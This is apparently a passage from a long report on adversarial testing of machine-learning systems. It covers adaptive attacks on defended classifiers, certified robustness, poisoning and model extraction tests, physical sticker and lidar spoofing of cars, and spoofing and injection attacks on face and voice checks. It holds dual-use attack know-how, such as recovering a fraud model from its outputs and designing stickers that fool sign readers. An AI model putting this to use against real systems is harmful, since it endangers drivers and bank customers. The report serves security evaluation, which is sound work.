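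Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The inventors knew about the earlier failures, and most had run adaptive tests of their own, but those tests weren't thorough enough. There is no standard procedure for an adaptive attack, because the attacker has to work out what a particular defence depends on and target that. This is hard for the person who built the defence and wants it to work, which is a good reason to pay somebody else to try.

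A defended model's test results can also be suspiciously good. Niewzwaag and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Their defended neural network then reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.96 on attacked loans, while an undefended one reached only 0.90 on ordinary loans. An attack should not make defaults easier to predict. The most likely explanation is that the altered records carried traces of the attack and the model learned to recognise them, which would not help against an attacker who used a different method. Niewzwaag and colleagues also found that the protection transferred poorly to random corruption of the data. Testers should run a new attack on a defended model, using its own parameters, before they conclude that the defence works.

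The owner also learns little from a success rate alone about where to look for the fault. In *TA3*, a tool for attacking decision trees, Jin and Chen (2024) want testers also to find out how easily an attack works with random settings and targets, and whether some kinds of input or parts of the model are more vulnerable than others. The card processor would find it more useful to know that most successful frauds involved small purchases at petrol stations than to know that 12% of attacks succeeded.

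### How robust the best models are

Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up under this testing, and it only partly works. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 defended image classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best model in that test classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. The 98 models in the test averaged 53.44% under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories, 30 models averaged 46.69% under attack with half the permitted change.

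The most robust CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, which suggests that progress has been slow. Even with very small changes and a simple task, an attacker can fool the best defended classifier on nearly one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Bunzel also found that defended models were, on average, 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. A bank might reasonably reject such a defence if it would make the bank's fraud model refuse many more honest customers.

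These figures are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack could lower them. RobustBench excludes some defences that only hinder gradient attacks. According to its description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it also invites adaptive attacks besides AutoAttack so that developers do not tune their defences to one test. The figures assume that an attacker can feed a digital file directly to the model, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to work through a camera.

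### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the search for an attack with a proof that no attack up to a certain size can succeed. This proof is easy for the linear fraud model. If every feature may move by up to ε, the score can fall by at most 100 × 0.1 × ε, so the flagged purchase with a score of 0.4 stays flagged whenever ε is below 0.04, regardless of the attacker's skill or number of queries.

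For large neural networks, the most practical method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins a share *p* of the votes, above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

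R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The system has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error, which the owner can choose in advance. It also needs many classifications for each input, and that may be too slow for card payments.

Here R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range already reaches that limit, and a sticker far exceeds it.

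The proof does not show that the classifier's answer was correct, so a model that mistakes a fraud for an honest purchase can have a certificate for that mistake. A certificate for one purchase also does not prevent the thief from making another with a different amount in a different shop. A buyer of the classifier who receives a certified figure should therefore ask which changes it covers and whether the attackers in the threat model are limited to those changes. The claim that a classifier is "certified against adversarial attack" has no definite meaning unless the seller states a radius.

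### Poisoning and model extraction as test items

Testing with altered inputs leaves the model unchanged. If outsiders can influence the training data, the testers should also try to poison an isolated copy of the model. For the card processor, they might add purchases that imitate a planned fraud but are labeled "honest", retrain the copy, and measure how many such purchases it takes for the fraud to get through. Needing only ten would be much more alarming than needing a hundred thousand. The testers should also check whether anyone at the processor would have noticed the additions, and whether the processor can return to an earlier version of the model.

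Model extraction tests how much an attacker could learn from the system's outputs. If the fraud model returned exact probabilities, the testers could convert each one back into a score, which gives an equation in the model's weights. The model has 100 weights and one constant, so 101 well-chosen queries would be enough to recover it completely. If it returned only approvals and refusals, they would need many more queries, and more again for a neural network. The report should give the number of queries, how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs, and whether altered inputs prepared on the copy also cause errors in the original. The processor can then stop sending exact scores to its merchants if it doesn't need to. Proofpoint's customers would similarly have been safer if the filter had kept its scores out of the headers.

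## Spoofing road-sign readers, driver assistance and sensors

In the attacks on classifiers described so far, the attacker sends a file straight to a model. A car's model gets its pictures from the car's camera, so an attacker on the street has to change something the camera will see, such as a sign or the road surface. Researchers have done this since 2017, mostly against models on their own computers. When one team tried published methods on four production cars, nearly all of its attempts failed.

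### From a file to a road sign

A moving camera captures a stop sign from a different distance and angle in every frame, and the light changes too. An alteration of a few shades per pixel may be too faint for a camera to record, and printers can't reproduce every colour. Many digital attacks also alter the whole picture, but an attacker on the street can't change what is behind the sign.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers to survive these conditions. They computed a single alteration that worked on average across many pictures of the sign from various distances and angles. They confined it to patches that resemble graffiti and penalised colours that a printer would get wrong. They put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier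 labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. When they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone filming from the car, the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

The experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers had built the classifier and knew its parameters, and they cropped each picture by hand around the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the classifier read the sign as a speed limit in about 70% of pictures.

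The cropping matters because a car's camera captures a whole street scene, and a program called a detector has to find the sign in it. *Adversarial camera stickers*, a 2019 paper, describes a dispute over whether physical attacks could work outside the laboratory. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) took the sceptics' side, but Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to fool a popular detector.

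### Early attacks on cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently deceived a car's commercial sign reader in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the system's internal workings.

In the same year, Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a study of a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The team first tried to make the car overlook a lane marking. This worked only with patches conspicuous enough for a driver to notice. The team concluded that the lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lines.

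The team then tried to exploit this tolerance, since a system that accepts incomplete lines might also accept marks that aren't lines. It put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The self-steering car detected them as a continuation of its right-hand line and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The team's account of this attack doesn't give the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how often the error happens.

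In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla said this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla also told the team its report did not qualify for the company's bug bounty. Experts cited in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought the attack fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

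Tesla's reply depends on the driver noticing in time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems steer out of their lane before a driver could react. Anyone who orders a test of driver assistance should therefore decide beforehand whether the driver counts as a defence and what reaction time the testers may assume.

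The team also switched on the car's automatic wipers by showing a pattern on a television in front of the windscreen. The effect was harmless, but the method is useful to testers. The team could not reproduce its calculated alterations in front of a real camera, so it displayed candidate patterns on the screen and used the car's responses to guide the search.

### Published attacks on four production cars

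These demonstrations did not show whether an attack on one car would work on another. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They presented the paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in February 2025. The cars were four of these five: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers don't say which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

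The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used two public detection models to compute the stickers. One car could read both stop signs and speed limits, and each of the others could read one of the two, which gave five functions to attack. With three attack methods and two models, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one three times. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

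Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models. The reported rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. A version of the method by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two that worked.

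A missing symbol on the dashboard also does not show that a collision would follow. The driver can still see the sign, and the researchers did not measure whether any car braked. Their university, UC Irvine (2025), described the study more dramatically, warning of ignored road commands and sudden emergency braking.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

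### A car that remembers signs

The researchers suspected that the cars were hard to spoof because they keep detected signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds after it disappears from view. A car with this memory needs to recognise a sign only once on its approach, so stickers that work in most frames may still fail.

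| Car and sign | Remembers a hidden sign | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The results for individual cars fit this explanation poorly. The only car without the memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car the stickers deceived had the memory. Memory may well have protected the other cars that had it, but stickers computed on public models may also not work on an unfamiliar commercial model. Wang and colleagues call the memory only a potential major factor and say finding the causes will take further study.

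The memory does change which attacks are worth trying. Suppose a car has *m* chances to recognise and store a sign, and the attack wins each one with probability *x*. To hide a real sign, the attack must win every time, but to make a false sign appear it has to win only once:

P(hide) = xᵐ

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five chances and *x* at 50%, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time and makes one appear 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues use a fuller version of this calculation, in which *x* varies with distance. They applied it to one hiding method that had worked in an average of 47.5% of frames against a model whose parameters they knew. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the method worked in only 3.1% of frames, so a car would probably have stored the sign there. This reduced the method's estimated success rate to 5.2%. Another method can both hide stop signs and create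 false ones. Its estimated success rates against unfamiliar models were 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for creating them.

The formula treats the chances as independent, but the same stickers in the same light will often succeed or fail on all of them together, which would bring the two percentages closer. Still, the researchers tried only hiding attacks on the production cars, so the 28 failures are little evidence about false signs.

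The formula also suggests that the slow speed of the tests made it easier for the cars to read the signs. If a car can read a sign from 30 metres and needs a second to store it, it has about 13 chances at 5 mph but only two at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on each chance would then hide the sign on about 25% of slow approaches and 81% of fast ones. The speed limit on the roof kept everyone safe, but the same stickers might work more often on a road, where cars drive faster.

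Attackers can also project false signs. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a projector showed false traffic signs to a vehicle's camera and the vehicle treated them as real. If a car keeps signs in memory, an attacker might need to project one for only a second or so, and would leave nothing behind on the road.

### Lasers and mirrors

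Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. A reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, so the object is about 30 metres away. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that an attacker can send pulses that the sensor registers as reflections, so that it records points where there is no object. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sensor or alter its data afterwards. In early experiments, researchers recorded a lidar's pulses and replayed them from another position, which created false points farther away than the device replaying them.

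Much of the early research used a single older lidar sensor. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern, which makes false reflections harder to insert. The attacker also has to keep a laser pointed at a moving target, and for years attacks worked only on vehicles travelling at 5 km/h or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that tracks a vehicle's lidar and aims automatically. When they tested making an object disappear, they still kept the vehicle at 5 km/h to avoid damage, and they ran the test on a private road at night with a person driving. The target was a research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a commercial robotaxi.

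Lidar spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers aimed lasers at real ground vehicles and caused three common positioning algorithms to err by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors instead of lasers to add objects to a lidar's view or remove them, causing hazardous driving decisions in Autoware. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) disturbed lidars with electromagnetic signals, even though the lidars had undergone strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. These tests mainly cover accidental interference, so passing them is weak evidence that a lidar can withstand a signal chosen by an attacker.

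A false reading doesn't necessarily change how the vehicle drives. The review *SoK* (2025) traces each type of attack from the sensor to the vehicle's movement and lists the conditions that must hold along the way. Making an object disappear from lidar causes a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when combining sensor data and the attacker sustains the attack almost continuously while the object is close. A tester who reports only that the lidar missed a pedestrian has checked only the first step in this sequence.

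### Whether laboratory attacks exaggerate the danger

This evidence may mean that researchers overstate the danger because they attack a model on its own. The 28 failures support this reading, as does earlier work cited in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, in which attacks that hid objects from a model more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system.

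On the other reading, the complete system is safer only until an attacker studies it. The stickers that Wang and colleagues tried came from researchers who did not know about the cars' memory. An attacker who does know about it can target the distances at which the car first reads a sign, or use false signs instead. Tencent's team reverse-engineered the car's software before designing the lane attack, which succeeded by exploiting a strength of the system.

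Researchers have also begun to attack models that plan the whole drive. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that one such model came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases with adversarial patches, up from 4.9% without them. The patches never made it leave the road or drive the wrong way, and the test used a benchmark built from driving logs rather than a moving vehicle. The attack in *Beyond Crash* (2026) is meant to steer a vehicle to a place the attacker chooses while the vehicle appears to drive normally. Its physical tests used a small model car indoors.

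No test described here gave a skilled team both a current production car and enough time to adapt its attacks to that car. The failed attacks are therefore good evidence about an attacker who copies published stickers, but weak evidence about one who buys the car and experiments for a month. A realistic threat model should include the second kind of attacker, because anyone can buy these cars.

### How to test a vehicle

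Testers should attack both the model and the complete vehicle. Many researchers test only the model. Automotive Testing Technology International describes an attack with artificially worn signs that succeeded almost every time against some recognition models, in experiments with image datasets and photographs of printed signs. Only a test on the vehicle shows whether such an attack works on a car. If it works on the model but fails on the car, the testers should find out what stopped it, because a defence such as a second sensor may not work in fog.

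Tests should cover several distances, angles, speeds and kinds of light. Testers also need to drive past an unaltered sign each time, as a baseline. Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if their classifier read the unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

A spoofing test should measure what the vehicle does. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) shows how an outside team can do this. The researchers drove a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ on a test track with a dummy vehicle on a moving platform, and recorded how the cars responded. They ran only a few tests and spoofed nothing, but testers could add a doctored sign to the same set-up. Simulation is safer for attacks that might cause a crash. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated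 an attack together with emergency braking and the driver's reactions, which it notes earlier studies had largely ignored.

The report should list every failed attempt, with the number of runs. Three failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. More runs take a long time outdoors. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs of each test, and estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Testers could use three runs to pick the most promising attacks, then repeat those at the same hour on several days.

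### What vehicle approval requires

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. The official text on EUR-Lex (2025) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a sign reader that accepts false signs would fit that definition. According to The Art of Service's *UNECE WP.29 R155*, a third-party summary, the manufacturer must test the vehicle as a whole and show that its protective measures work against the risks it has identified. Guidelines from the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) also include a section on technical assessment and testing.

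The regulation calls for security tests, but the manufacturer's list of risks seems to determine whether those tests include putting stickers on a stop sign. A manufacturer that agreed with Tesla's 2019 reply might leave the attack out. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), an amendment in force since January 2024 improved the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing threats. But spoofing can also mean sending false satellite signals, and two of the 2022 working papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* are about satellite navigation. Proposals from May 2026 concern converted vehicles and connected equipment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

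ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives manufacturers a process for assessing and reducing risks but leaves them to choose which attacks to test.

The EU has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to their preamble on EUR-Lex, these rules rely heavily on traffic scenarios relevant to how the vehicle will be used. Such scenarios could include a doctored sign, but handling ordinary traffic well does not show that a vehicle can resist deliberate deception.

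## Testing face and voice checks against impostors

Biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, voices or fingerprints, is probably the field of AI where commissioned attacks have become most routine, so it gives some idea of what routine attacks achieve. A company that sells face checks to banks can order a spoofing test from an accredited laboratory, which already has a set of attacks, a timetable and a pass mark. A carmaker, by contrast, can largely decide for itself whether anyone tests its car on stop signs altered with stickers before the car goes on sale.

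A biometric check has to determine whether a sample matches the stored face or voice and whether it comes from a live person at the sensor. A liveness detector does the second job. An impostor normally has to pass both tests.

An impostor can present a photograph, a mask or a recorded voice to the sensor, which is called a presentation attack. He can also bypass the sensor by injecting a prepared video into the camera feed, so that the software treats it as live. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs explains that the best liveness detectors easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, so attackers have a reason to bypass the camera. An injected video has no screen edges or reflections for a detector to find.

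### The error rates

The international standard for testing liveness detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (current edition 2023). It defines most of the rates that appear in test reports, but the false accept and false reject rates come from older standards on ordinary recognition.

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks with one kind of object that the liveness detector takes for a live person |
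| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of attacks with one kind of object in which the whole system accepts the impostor |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the liveness detector takes for attacks |
| False accept rate (FAR) | Share of attempts under someone else's name that succeed when the person makes no effort to deceive |
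| False reject rate (FRR) | Share of genuine users' attempts that the whole system rejects |

A seller can truthfully advertise a false accept rate of one in 10,000 for a face check that accepts any good photograph of the victim. Testers measure that rate by comparing people's own faces with other people's records, and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) warns that it gives no information about a dedicated attack.

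A low rate of accepted attacks isn't enough either, because a system that rejected everybody would have a perfect score. iBeta, an American test laboratory, at first didn't limit how many genuine users a product could reject. According to iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, it later set a limit of 20%, then lowered it to 15%, or 10% for its hardest test. A bank would still lose many customers if its face check rejected 15% of them.

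### Why the standard counts each kind of mask separately

Suppose a laboratory tests a face check with three kinds of mask, 50 times each, and the system accepts 0, 1 and 5 of the attempts. The pooled acceptance rate is 4% (6 of 150), but the rates for the three kinds are 0%, 2% and 10%. An impostor who knows these results will use the third mask, so 10% is a better measure of the danger than 4%, although 50 attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

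The pooled rate also depends on which failed attacks the laboratory includes. Adding two kinds of printed photograph that never worked, again with 50 tries each, would lower it to 2.4%, even though the third mask would work as often as before.

ISO/IEC gives a more extreme example with ten kinds of attack object. One system detects every attack with nine of the kinds and none with the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another detects 85% of the attacks with each kind. The first system has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time. The first system would be the better choice only if something else prevented attackers from using that kind of object.

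The standard therefore requires testers to analyse each kind of object separately. A kind, which the standard calls a species, consists of objects made by the same method from different people's features. For example, paper masks of ten volunteers, all made the same way, would be one kind.

The choice of which kinds of fake to test is harder to justify statistically than the choice of volunteers. A laboratory can recruit people who represent a bank's customers, but nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible masks. According to ISO/IEC, it is easy to define tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint from existing materials by varying thickness, moisture, age and mixture. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not carry over to new materials. An error rate above zero proves only that a fake can succeed. A more experienced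 tester might succeed more often with the same recipe, and another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the rate.

So despite its percentages, a liveness test resembles an ordinary penetration test in giving little evidence about attacks that nobody tried.

### What happens in the laboratory

iBeta holds its accreditation from a NIST programme that audits its procedures and report templates. Before a test, the laboratory records the product's exact version and the device that will capture the samples. It also establishes whether it will test the liveness detector alone or the complete system. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) explains that clients cannot choose the attacks, which removes one way for a seller to buy an easy pass.

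Volunteers pose for photographs, record videos or sit for a cast of their face, and the laboratory uses these to make its attack objects. This makes the test harder for the product, because a thief would seldom get such good material. If the product asks users to smile or blink, the testers adapt the objects to do so.

| iBeta level | Time | Testers' experience | Typical objects | Attacks that may succeed |
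|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours per volunteer or kind | None | Photographs, paper masks and short videos, costing up to $30 per kind | 0% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 days per volunteer or kind | At least one earlier test of the same type | Silicone, latex or resin masks and 3D animation, costing up to $300 per kind | 1% |
| 3 | 7 days per kind, 4 days per volunteer | At least ten earlier tests and 16 hours of research | Hyper-realistic masks, with special surroundings and accessories | 5% |

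In 2022, a Level 1 test of a liveness detector used ten volunteers and six kinds of object, with 150 attacks for each kind, or 900 in total. A Level 2 test used five kinds of object and 750 attacks. Tests of complete systems were smaller, with 360 attacks at Level 1 and 300 at Level 2.

These levels and limits are iBeta's own. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report but sets no pass mark, so no product can be "ISO certified". iBeta still used the word "certification" until an audit in March 2019. It gives a successful client a letter confirming that it tested a particular version of the product according to the standard and that the product stayed within iBeta's limits.

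iBeta's public list contains 31 letters dated between January and mid-July 2026. About half are for Level 1 only. Three are for Level 3, which the laboratory introduced for faces in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. Many sellers evidently find the cheaper letters sufficient for their customers. The list doesn't show how many products failed or how many attempts the successful ones needed, because iBeta publishes a letter only if the client agrees.

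### What a FIDO certificate allows

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, certifies face verification software that compares a selfie with the picture on an identity document. The programme began in 2024. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* quotes a description of the programme as "built by industry for industry". One editor of the current requirements is from iProov, which sells face checks and holds one of the certificates. Accredited outside laboratories do the testing.

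The laboratory chooses 14 kinds of attack object and makes one of each for 15 volunteers, or 210 objects. It presents each object ten times, for 150 attacks per kind and 2,100 in total. The system may accept at most 7% of the attacks of any one kind (10 of 150) and about 4% of all attacks (84 of 2,100). The product in the example with three masks would fail because it accepted too many attacks with the third mask, even though its pooled rate was 4%.

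Both limits leave an impostor some room. A product could accept ten attacks with each of eight kinds and none with the other six, and it would still pass with 80. The FIDO Alliance limits a user to five transactions, though the laboratory turns this limit off during the test. If each of an impostor's five tries had an independent 10-in-150 chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

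1 − (1 − 10/150)⁵ ≈ 29%

The tries are probably not independent. All ten successes might have come from the mask of one volunteer whose face the system handles badly. An impostor could then get into one account in 15 but would gain nothing by trying each of the others five times. The certificate does not show whether the successes were concentrated in this way.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* shows buyers an IAPAR of 0.00% and a false reject rate of 0.14% on the certificate for iProov's Dynamic Liveness 9.0.3. The certificate for a product from the Finnish company Candour gives 1.76% and 4.40%. An IAPAR of 1.76% would correspond to 37 successes in 2,100 attacks, so it appears to be a rate pooled across all 14 kinds of attack. The 37 successes could be spread fairly evenly across those kinds, or a single kind of paper mask could account for ten of them. The laboratory's report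 has to include the rate for the most successful kind, but only the vendor may share that report, so a buyer should ask the vendor for it.

FIDO sorts attacks into three levels by the time, expertise and equipment they require, and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's features. For faces, Level A includes printed photographs and simple deepfake videos made from one picture. Level B includes paper masks and videos of the victim. Level C includes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and more sophisticated deepfakes. Laboratories test six kinds of attack from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C. iBeta describes FIDO's Level B as similar to its own Level 2 and mentions latex masks as an example, although FIDO puts theatrical masks in Level C. Buyers therefore can't assume that similar-sounding levels involve similar attacks.

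The count of 14 kinds can also make a test look more varied than it is, because photographs from two makes of printer count as two kinds. FIDO limits this by requiring the laboratory to tailor four of the Level B kinds to the product and to get its selection approved.

For voice checks, Level A consists of recordings of the victim saying anything. Level B includes recordings of the required phrase, phrases assembled from separate words, and cheap voice synthesisers trained on short samples. Synthesisers trained on long, high-quality recordings belong to Level C. Voice checks can obtain FIDO certification as components of devices such as phones, with a limit of 15% or 7% for each kind of attack, depending on the certificate. Most letters on iBeta's list concern faces, but a few concern voice, including a Level 1 letter from December 2024 for Veridas's Voice Shield.

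FIDO's limits have become stricter. A January 2018 draft would have let a product pass even if nearly half the attacks with one kind of object succeeded. By August 2020 the limit was 7%, although a lower certificate level with a 15% limit followed a year later. This suggests that products can now reject simple objects much more reliably than FIDO once expected. It doesn't prove that the tests caused the improvement, since cameras and training data also improved in those years.

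### Attacks behind the camera

Neither ISO/IEC 30107-3 nor FIDO's certification includes laboratory tests of camera-feed injection. The ISO standard covers only attacks at the capture device. FIDO requires vendors of face verification to document their protections against injection, and a laboratory checks the documents. The FIDO Alliance says future versions may include laboratory penetration testing.

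One protection is a challenge the attacker can't prepare for. The system might shine coloured lights on the user's face in a random order, or ask him to say a phrase he hasn't seen. A video made in advance would show the wrong colours or contain the wrong words. FIDO expects this to work best against less sophisticated attackers. An attacker who could generate a convincing face in real time could respond to the challenge.

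The first formal specification for injection tests is *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), or CEN/TS 18099, from the European standards body CEN. CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use over an initial three years. It defines the attacks, describes ways to detect them and gives guidance on writing a test plan. Testers must also check that the system still accepts legitimate users. A version in the Swedish catalogue, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard and excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. A laboratory can therefore follow the injection specification without testing presentation attacks such as masks, so a buyer who wants both types of attack covered has to order both tests.

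The first working draft of an international successor to the European specification, ISO/IEC 25456 *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), went out for comments in April 2025. It uses the European specification as its starting point, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The drafting group includes specialists in biometrics and in security. Hughes explains in the article that biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed from large numbers of trials, while security testers ask "did I get in or not?"

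The security testers' question suits injection better. A paper mask may work on one try in twenty because of the light or the angle. An attacker who has found a way to replace the camera's pictures can often send the same file again, and one success shows that the route works. The biometric testers' statistics are still useful for the injected video, because the system may detect some deepfakes and miss others.

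### Who insists on these tests

Customers are one source of pressure. iBeta tells companies hoping to sell to banks that the banks will say which test they require. A bank can make a letter a condition of its contract, but that condition applies only to its own supplier.

Public rules are beginning to cover injection attacks too. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines set requirements for US federal agencies' identity systems, and the 2025 revision added detection of these attacks. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has published criteria for the revised version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. After a test by the laboratory Ingenium, iProov said it was the first vendor independently confirmed to meet the new biometric requirements. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for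 biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* relies on the company's own announcement for this claim.

In the EU, companies with a special legal status, known as qualified trust service providers, must verify people's identities before issuing such things as electronic signatures. In mid-2025, the European standard ETSI 119 461 was on track to require these providers to demonstrate high-level certification against both presentation and injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*. Unissey, a French vendor, had by then passed an injection test at the "substantial" level and hoped to reach the high level in 2026.

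An ordinary shop or employer that buys a face check has no comparable duty, and the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to these checks.

### What open evaluations found

In an open evaluation, one organiser runs the same attacks on many systems and publishes all the results. NIST did this for faces in 2023, in Part 10 of its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. It tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on nine types of attack, which ranged from a photograph held up to the camera to elaborate masks. Some algorithms detected a particular type well, but none detected them all. The algorithms worked from the pictures alone, without special sensors or challenges to the user, so a complete product might do better. The results still support the decision to count each type separately, since a good average could have hidden a type that an algorithm nearly always missed.

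Researchers have tested detectors of fake voices in the ASVspoof challenges since 2015. Teams develop detectors on one set of genuine and fake recordings, and the organisers score them on another. The usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. In 2021, the lowest rate was 1.32% for synthetic speech sent over telephone networks and 15.64% for deepfake speech in compressed audio, which included recordings from sources the teams had not trained on. The 2024 challenge added adversarial attacks on the detectors.

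Detectors often do much worse on fakes unlike those in their training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested openly available detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they rank fakes above genuine items, fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect score is guessing. Commercial detectors did better, and a bank's face check can also challenge the user, which a detector of online videos can't. But a vendor that reports 99% accuracy on deepfakes should be able to say which tools made them and whether it trained the detector on fakes from the same tools.

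In an older experiment, reported in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues used the parameters of a face recognition model to compute coloured patterns for glasses frames that would deceive it. The model identified a male researcher wearing the printed frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of pictures. A liveness detector might not have helped, because a live person was in front of the camera. FIDO's examples of face attacks don't include such glasses, but a laboratory could propose them among the four attacks it tailors to the product.

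### When a tested system still lets impostors in

It is hard to establish from public information whether impostors have defeated a product that had passed its test. A bank that loses money this way has little reason to announce which version of whose software failed, and the letters and certificates don't cover what happened later. But the rules and dates show several ways it could happen.

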